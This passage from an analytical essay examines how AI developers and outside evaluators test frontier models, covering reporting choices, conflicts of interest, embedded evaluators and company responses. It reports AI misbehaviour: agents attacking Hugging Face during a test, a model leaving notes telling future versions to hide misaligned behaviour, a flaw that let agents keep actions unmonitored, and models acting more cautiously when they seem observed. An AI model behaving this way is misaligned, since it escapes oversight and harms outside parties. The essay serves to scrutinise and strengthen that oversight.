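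If nobody sets the pass mark beforehand, a developer can count almost any score as a pass, so a dangerous model is almost as likely to pass as a safe one. The developer can also change how it interprets a test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that models had become too good at one biology test for the test to rule out danger. As Stein-Perlman points out, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 didn't mention this and simply said that the models were below the threshold.

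He also found signs of weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.21, though METR had already got the same model to score 0.51. Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain why. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

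DeepMind's correction made its model look more dangerous, which is evidence that companies don't always choose the more flattering number. Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, because there is too little public information for a systematic study. Haste or inexperience could explain these examples as well as commercial motives. A reader should correct for weak elicitation whatever its cause.

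### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also choose whether to report on its model before or after adding safeguards. A capability test makes a model look safe if it knows little but complies with harmful requests, and a refusal test does the same for a model that knows a lot but refuses well. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results from both stages.

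Few of the companies reviewed reported both what their models could do without safeguards and how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's system card for o1 covered both. Anthropic reported what a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 could do but not how well the safeguards worked, while Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta gave a single sentence about whether Llama 3.1 would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and didn't say which version it had tested.

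The researchers illustrated the problem with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models rarely refuse. They then asked the models 39 openly dangerous questions and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
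|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Someone who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, while someone who saw only the second would treat o1 like Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 had far more knowledge and would be more useful to an attacker who got past its refusals. The models are old, there were only 39 questions, and a shorter version, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), calls the thresholds used for safe and unsafe scores arbitrary. The example shows how the two numbers can differ, but it doesn't show which of the four models was safe to release.

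One objection is that a safety case needs only one sound argument, such as that the model can't help with a weapon. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards would work on the next, more capable model. A simpler reply is that a developer that can choose which number to publish has two chances to look good. In the earlier example, a choice between two suites made a pass weaker evidence, moving the figure from 0.22 to 0.36.

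They also discuss the practical objection that a version of the model made to refuse nothing could be stolen. They think developers can manage this risk by securing such models and restricting access to them, and they would allow developers to share the most sensitive results only with governments.

### Whether later reports are better

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, addresses much of this criticism. It includes jailbreak tests run without the public version's classifiers, results for simulated workplace tasks with and without the confirmation policy, and many of the counts needed to calculate error margins. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, which had strong hacking scores, had reached the Critical level, whereas in 2025 it had published strong scores and concluded that its models weren't dangerous.

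Anthropic argued in the automated research section of its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work of its entry-level researchers, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence in the corrected version it expected Anthropic to publish, but it thought the evidence was inadequate to establish the conclusion.

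Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey could not distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 49% chance, so it would be little use to a developer whose limit is 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

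Employees also read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a dangerous level "out or in", and one table contained questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five employees gave one of the more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly gave an answer below the threshold, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement.

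METR saw no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the worrying answers can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe that a model meets the threshold, but one of them misreads the question and answers "unlikely", while three of the other twelve misread it and give worrying answers. A follow-up with the six who gave worrying answers corrects the three who misread the question, but nobody checks the believer who answered "unlikely", so the final count is three instead of four. The error is small here, but it always makes the model look safer. Following up with everyone would have avoided it.

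METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. So a developer can publish a conclusion that is right but poorly supported, and readers need outside evidence to tell whether it is right.

### A promise to pause

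A developer can limit its freedom to interpret results by saying in advance what it will do if the results are bad. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did this by committing the company to pause, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

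A reasonable argument for Anthropic's policy change is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies may end up with the most capable models, which could make everyone less safe. But under the new policy, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the competition is closest, which is also when it has most to gain from reading a borderline result favourably.

The old commitment had a drawback too. Employees have a strong reason not to find an unfavourable result if it automatically leads to an expensive pause, and they can be more candid if it leads only to a report and some extra safeguards. In November, before any model had met Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research in tests, the company determined that it had met the threshold. That is consistent with greater candour but also with simple caution, so one case can't show whether the change made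 the company's readings more honest.

### Damaging results that developers published

Developers do not always hide bad results and avoid delays, which makes the sceptic's argument much weaker than it would otherwise be. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra before it had firm evidence that the model had reached the Critical level, and the next month it reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Delays like these cost a company revenue and may help its rivals.

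OpenAI also published a 37-page report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and asked METR and Redwood Research for a separate analysis, which ran to 91 pages. This is less impressive as voluntary disclosure, because the victim was another company and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two outside groups to examine only events from July 7 to July 13, so readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what led up to the attack and what the company did afterwards.

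Publishing unfavourable test results is better evidence of candour when only the developer knew about them. Many of the worst figures in Astra's system card, though, belong to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a bad result for the old model makes the new one look better. But the card also reports unflattering facts about Astra itself that a company publishing only what helped its sales would have left out. These include Astra's less revealing reasoning and its attacks on outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation.

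Anthropic could have prevented METR from publishing its critical review, but didn't. Such cases show that developers don't always withhold unfavourable results when they can. But readers can't judge how often developers withhold results by looking only at the ones they publish. For any particular model, a list of tests drawn up in advance would be more informative than the developer's reputation for candour.

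### What outside evaluators stand to lose

Most outside evaluators need something from the developer, even though they don't profit from a model's release. *About METR* says that METR is funded by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. METR does use a significant amount of free computing on these companies' models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says METR disclosed in a report that this computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of these companies' staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

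METR has been unusually specific about how its relationships with AI companies affect its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. In the report, METR says that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted their redactions. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

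Most editors would cut a claim like that, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator that cuts doubtful criticism and keeps doubtful praise will produce a report that is too favourable, even if every sentence in it is true. Readers can't check whether METR applied the same standard to criticism and praise. Customers or regulators who want to know which of the four companies is the most careful also can't use the report to decide.

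In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has commercial ties, as an embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. The two companies also do business together related to getting firms to adopt Anthropic's tools. NPR found that their press releases did not acknowledge or address the potential conflict of interest.

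On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter listing conditions for an embedded evaluator's independence: AI companies shouldn't own or govern it, it shouldn't do other significant business with them, and its pay shouldn't depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The collapse of the energy company Enron shows why that condition might matter. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

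### Shared funders and former colleagues

Money from donors can create a less direct conflict. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. He found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the forum's members, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Critics with different politics have made similar complaints. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

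Bak-Coleman suggests judging these ties by the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many would, as they would if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspect oil companies. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the forum's written standard has serious gaps. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs at the company and pending job offers, and the standard does nothing about evaluators who go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

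None of this shows that an evaluator has changed a finding to please a funder, and Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. METR has many such ties, yet its review of Anthropic's survey included serious criticism. Staff ties are also hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked in nuclear power, said anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they are assessing.

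A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection to the developer might leave nobody competent to do the tests, and incompetent testers also report few problems because they miss them. It seems more practical to bar evaluators who have a current stake in the developer, such as shares, a consulting contract or a pending job offer, and to require disclosure of all other connections.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose that developers no longer choose their own evaluators. AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. At present developers make that choice, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside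 Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested a very similar reform. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

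In that half, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Since 93% of all factories got a clean report and only 41% met the limit, at least 88% of the factories breaking it must have got a clean report. A clean report therefore had a likelihood ratio of at least 0.88, so it gave almost no evidence that a factory met the limit.

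The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

The researchers chose at random which factories got the new system, so the results are strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. But they introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An AI fund that copied only the central payment might achieve much less.

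The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Many auditors in Gujarat were reporting false numbers, and nobody has shown anything like that among AI evaluators. Evaluators' conflicts of interest are more likely to affect judgement calls, such as which criticisms to leave out. Those are harder to check than a smoke reading, which has a legal limit and which a second technician can repeat the same week. The closest equivalent to a repeat reading would be to have a second team rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, or to secretly include a model with a planted fault and see whether the evaluator reports it.

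Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where there were enough qualified auditors to exchange one for another and the regulator could require factories to let them in. AI has few evaluators, and those that test models for biological weapons risks can't easily replace those that test for hacking. METR already takes no fees from the companies it assesses, so paying it from a central pool would change little. It could still lose access to the models, and a central pool can't prevent that if each developer remains free to decide whom to let in.

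## What outside evaluators may test and publish, and who must respond

An outside evaluator who wants to test a model before release needs the developer's permission, whoever pays for the work. The two sides agree on which risks the evaluator will examine, which version of the model it will get, whether the safeguards will be off, how much time it will have to test and what it may publish. These terms largely determine what the evaluation covers, and each limits what a reader can conclude from the results.

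Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. An evaluator that refuses poor terms may not get to test the model, so it has a reason to accept less than it needs.

### Checking the developer's claims

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's view, since the forum's members are AI developers. It describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. The forum thinks these assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams know the systems best.

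This approach works well for catching mistakes in tests the developer has already run. But if the developer in the five-area example asks outsiders to check only its claims about A (help with biological weapons) and B (cyberattacks), even a perfect check leaves C, D and E untested. An evaluator who can examine only the developer's claims can't conclude that those claims cover the right risks.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack the data or expertise to run its own tests. That is a good reason to bring them in for nuclear and radiological weapons. However, the forum leaves each developer to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

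In the letter mentioned earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers asked for wider coverage, with each developer bringing in several evaluation organisations across a range of priority risk areas. They also want evaluators to be free to report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff.

### What evaluators disclose under AEF-1

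AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes a checklist about how the evaluation was run and what conflicts of interest the evaluators had. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, helped to write the standard and has explained how it applies it. In its public reports, SecureBio undertakes to disclose:

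- which configurations of the model it could use, and for how long
- which evaluations it ran, with which tools and settings, and the results
- whether its access was too limited to judge any relevant capability or safeguard, and how that probably affected its view of the risk
- who funded the work, if anyone, and any other potential conflicts of interest
- whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions

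A reader with this information can work out much of what a phrase like "independently tested" leaves out. But the standard is voluntary and can't make a developer provide anything. An evaluator can follow its disclosure rules and still run a very limited assessment, although readers will be able to see how limited it was. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

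### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows what such a disclosure can reveal. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received only four business days (six calendar days). SecureBio notes in its disclosure that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

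Losing a day can reduce coverage by more than the share of time lost, because some of the work takes the same time however short the assessment is. If evaluators need two days to connect their tools and fix bugs, and then one day for each test, they can run three tests in five days but only two in four. Losing that day removes a third of the tests, whereas in a 20-day assessment it would remove one of 18. These numbers are invented, but any fixed set-up time has a similar effect.

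Lost time weakens favourable results much more than unfavourable ones, because in four days evaluators can do little to improve their tools or find out why the model failed a task. The shortened assessment could therefore support a firm conclusion that Astra has a dangerous ability, but only a weak conclusion that it lacks that ability.

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. In that time, it found that the model beat all of SecureBio's human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge. The model also did well on tasks where it worked as an agent, though SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

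Short deadlines seem to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra.

Developers can object that longer testing delays a model that people want to use. They could avoid much of the delay by giving evaluators earlier versions while training continues. But the evaluators would then have to repeat the important tests on the final version.

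### Which version, with which safeguards

SecureBio asks for versions of a model as close as possible to the one people will use, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training. Tests of these two kinds of version support different conclusions, as do the results before and after safeguards discussed earlier.

Suppose one model can answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and a filter blocks 90% of its answers. Testers who leave the filter on will get dangerous answers to 8% of the questions. Another model has no filter but can answer only 8% of the questions, so it gets the same score. The two models may be about equally dangerous to the public while the filter works, but if someone steals the first model's weights and runs it without the filter, it will give ten times as many dangerous answers as the second. Only a test without the filter can reveal this, but such a test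 can't show how well the filter works, so it doesn't support a claim that the public version is safe.

A refusal rate is also hard to interpret if readers don't know which safeguards were on. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, but they use both training and outside filters. If some of the filters were off when SecureBio tested Sol, the public version might refuse considerably more than 66%.

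SecureBio had access to several versions of Sol during its assessment and reported results for one it understood to be representative of the version OpenAI planned to launch. An outside evaluator usually has to take the developer's word for this. It could check by repeating a few tests on the released model, which would take much less time than the original assessment.

### Who controls what the public sees

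SecureBio shows its reports to the developer before publishing them so that the developer can identify confidential business information. But the developer has no authority to remove a result just because it is unfavourable. Because the reports concern biological weapons, SecureBio also withholds information that could help someone cause harm.

METR and Redwood Research accepted stricter terms for a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Each sent one researcher to the company between July 21 and August 11, 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

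These terms matter because readers can treat silence as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom argued, only if they know that something is missing. Readers can count a redaction against the developer if the evaluator marks it and explains how it affects the conclusions, but not if the evaluator isn't allowed to mention it. The METR and Redwood summary was still useful evidence of flaws because it reported several. A summary on the same terms that reported none would be much weaker evidence that the system was sound.

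According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has negotiated better terms for its work inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

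### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arose during development work inside OpenAI, while the company's agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test.

Safety researchers, including some at Apollo, have argued that placing outside evaluators inside OpenAI to monitor the tests might have averted it, according to 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*. Until then, companies had brought in outside reviewers only after training, shortly before release. Even a good review at that stage is too late to catch something that happens during development.

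The timing part of this argument is hard to dispute. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* notes that the period before release is also considered too short to detect misaligned behaviour or monitor risky uses inside the company. Some warning signs may appear only in training, so an evaluator who receives only the finished model might never learn of them. For example, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users.

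It is less certain that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had more access than any outsider and didn't prevent it. The METR and Redwood pilot provides some evidence that outsiders can notice what staff miss. In three weeks, two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. But they did this work after the attack, when everyone knew monitoring needed attention. Evaluators who arrived in June might have spent their time on something else.

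A developer can also test earlier without outsiders. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. After these tests, it restricts use of Astra models for a period before letting more of its staff work with them as coding agents. This addresses the timing problem, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of the results.

### The case for evaluators inside the company

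Embedded evaluators can examine evidence that visiting testers rarely see, such as training data, internal test results and records of models' ordinary work. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes deeper access more important, including access to a model's internal workings. Records of ordinary work may also help, because the model had less reason to suspect it was being tested.

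Apollo Research also thinks outsiders can make a developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets, by reviewing sensitive material and publishing only the conclusion. They can also build expertise in hidden misbehaviour by working with several companies, none of which has much commercial reason to develop it alone. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders do, and that sharing expertise works only if such assessments become normal across the industry. Apollo does this kind of work, so it would benefit from that change.

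In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Many AI safety researchers think the agreements fall well short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators' access is very narrow. She said only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

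Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, which here means models covertly working against their developers' intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes further limits on Apollo's access. The table compares Apollo's terms with what the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want.

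| | What the letter's signatories want | Apollo's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same relevant access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Information needed for the agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Candid, direct, one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | Staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Reasons for withholding information | Publication with time-limited redactions, only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or would threaten security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

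Under these terms, Apollo could still reach strong conclusions about the four claims, because it can compare training records with test results and internal use. It can't reach conclusions about other risks. In the rest of the programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. In the five-area example, most of this work would fall in area E (unauthorised actions by an agent). Four favourable reports would therefore leave a reader almost as uncertain about C (nuclear and radiological weapons) and D (mass persuasion) as before.

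### Objections to embedding

Embedded evaluators may come to depend on the people they assess. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects auditors with a badge and a desk to go to staff drinks on Fridays and befriend employees, which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

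Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless to someone who doesn't know where to look. So keeping evaluators away from staff would protect their independence but make them less effective. Rotating evaluators between companies might be a better compromise, because they could still talk to staff but would have less time to start feeling like part of any one company.

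Evaluators can also be less independent if they rely on a developer for money or future invitations, or if a rival developer owns a stake in them. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake alone wouldn't rule out the assessment.

AI companies fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* also considers the theft and manipulation of models, and proposes tools for matching security measures to the risks of access. The METR and Redwood pilot suggests that developers can manage much of this risk. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

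Evaluators also need to keep their held-out tests private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Running those tests on the developer's computers may reveal the questions. Security measures that protect the developer can therefore make the evaluation worse, unless the two sides find a way to protect the tests too.

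Scale may be the hardest problem. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly audit that role. METR and Redwood together had at most 32 working days of researchers' time in their pilot (two people for 16 days). Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 over four months, a big improvement, but they will spend them all on one kind of risk at one company. Repeating this for every priority risk at every leading developer would take far more specialists than the few dozen existing evaluation organisations are likely to have.

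If embedded evaluators chat with a model as if they were on the staff, it may also seem a little more careful than it is with ordinary users. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, published in August 2026, that kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also studying records of what the model did for other people.

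### Findings without a documented response

An outside evaluation makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often AI companies publicly act on such evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

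The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their predefined criteria for significant risk, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

The study counted a response only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This strict definition would exclude a fix that a company kept quiet because describing it would help attackers. It would also exclude a fix that a company didn't credit to the outside evaluator because it had already found the fault itself, and a general improvement in training that it never connected to a particular report.

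If companies had fixed 90 of the 179 faults but documented only 25 of the fixes, 65 of the 154 findings without a documented response (42%) would concern faults that no longer exist. The study doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower, and someone deciding whether to use one of these models can't tell either. If the company has said nothing, it is safest to assume that the fault remains until someone repeats the test on the current model.

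A developer's documented response doesn't prove that it fixed the problem. After a pilot review of its monitoring system, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. Readers can at least see from their public summary that OpenAI made this claim and that it was unverified.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of more open reporting. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The centre combined them with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI named the centre, explained what the flaws could have allowed and presented the collaboration as a way to find and fix such problems. OpenAI chose which examples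 to publish, so the post shows that public attribution is possible but not how often the company responds.

Governments rarely acted on the findings either. The Belfer Center study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had documented effects on policy, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies might respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms, inspired by these sectors, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. The comparison has limits because an inspector can measure the bacteria in a food sample much more reliably than an evaluator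 can measure a model's hidden tendencies. But a developer can answer a serious finding without a perfect measurement. A rule could, for example, give the developer 30 days to fix the fault, restrict the model or publicly explain why it is doing neither.

### What laws and agreements require

According to NPR, at the end of September 2026 no law both required outside evaluations and set out how extensive they must be. NPR says the EU's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers engage third-party evaluators. But the voluntary Code of Practice does require independent assessments in specified situations, as Koivula and Tlaie note.

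The code also does more than most such agreements to govern which risks are covered, because it generally calls for outside evaluation of each risk, apart from the exemption for similar models described earlier. But the developer still identifies the risks, and a risk missing from its list may not get an outside evaluator either.

The code's value also depends on who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on this question. Government institutes are also working on standards. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. The network has ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the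 United States.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This mainly commits them to having an audit, and an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its own safety procedures without testing any of the risks those procedures leave out. OpenAI has said that its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, although the assessments focus on alignment and safeguards in training and internal use.

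In a critique of the accord, *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who checks the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably gain from stricter rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide accreditation and funding. It states that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select. This exaggerates, since the Belfer Center found hundreds of reports by government institutes, academics and other organisations, but it fairly describes much of the testing before release.

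In September 2026, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She thinks they also need measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and rules requiring that deficiencies be fixed.

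Courts can hold a developer responsible after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits may give developers a strong reason to be careful, but they come too late to guide what evaluators test before a release.

A duty to fix faults could weaken testing if developers still control access. Suppose a company must delay a model whenever an outside evaluator finds a serious fault, but can decide how long the evaluator has and which risks it may examine. The easiest way to avoid delays is then to offer four days and a narrow scope. A law that requires developers to respond to findings would therefore also need to give evaluators a right to adequate time and access, including to test for risks that the developer would rather leave unexamined.
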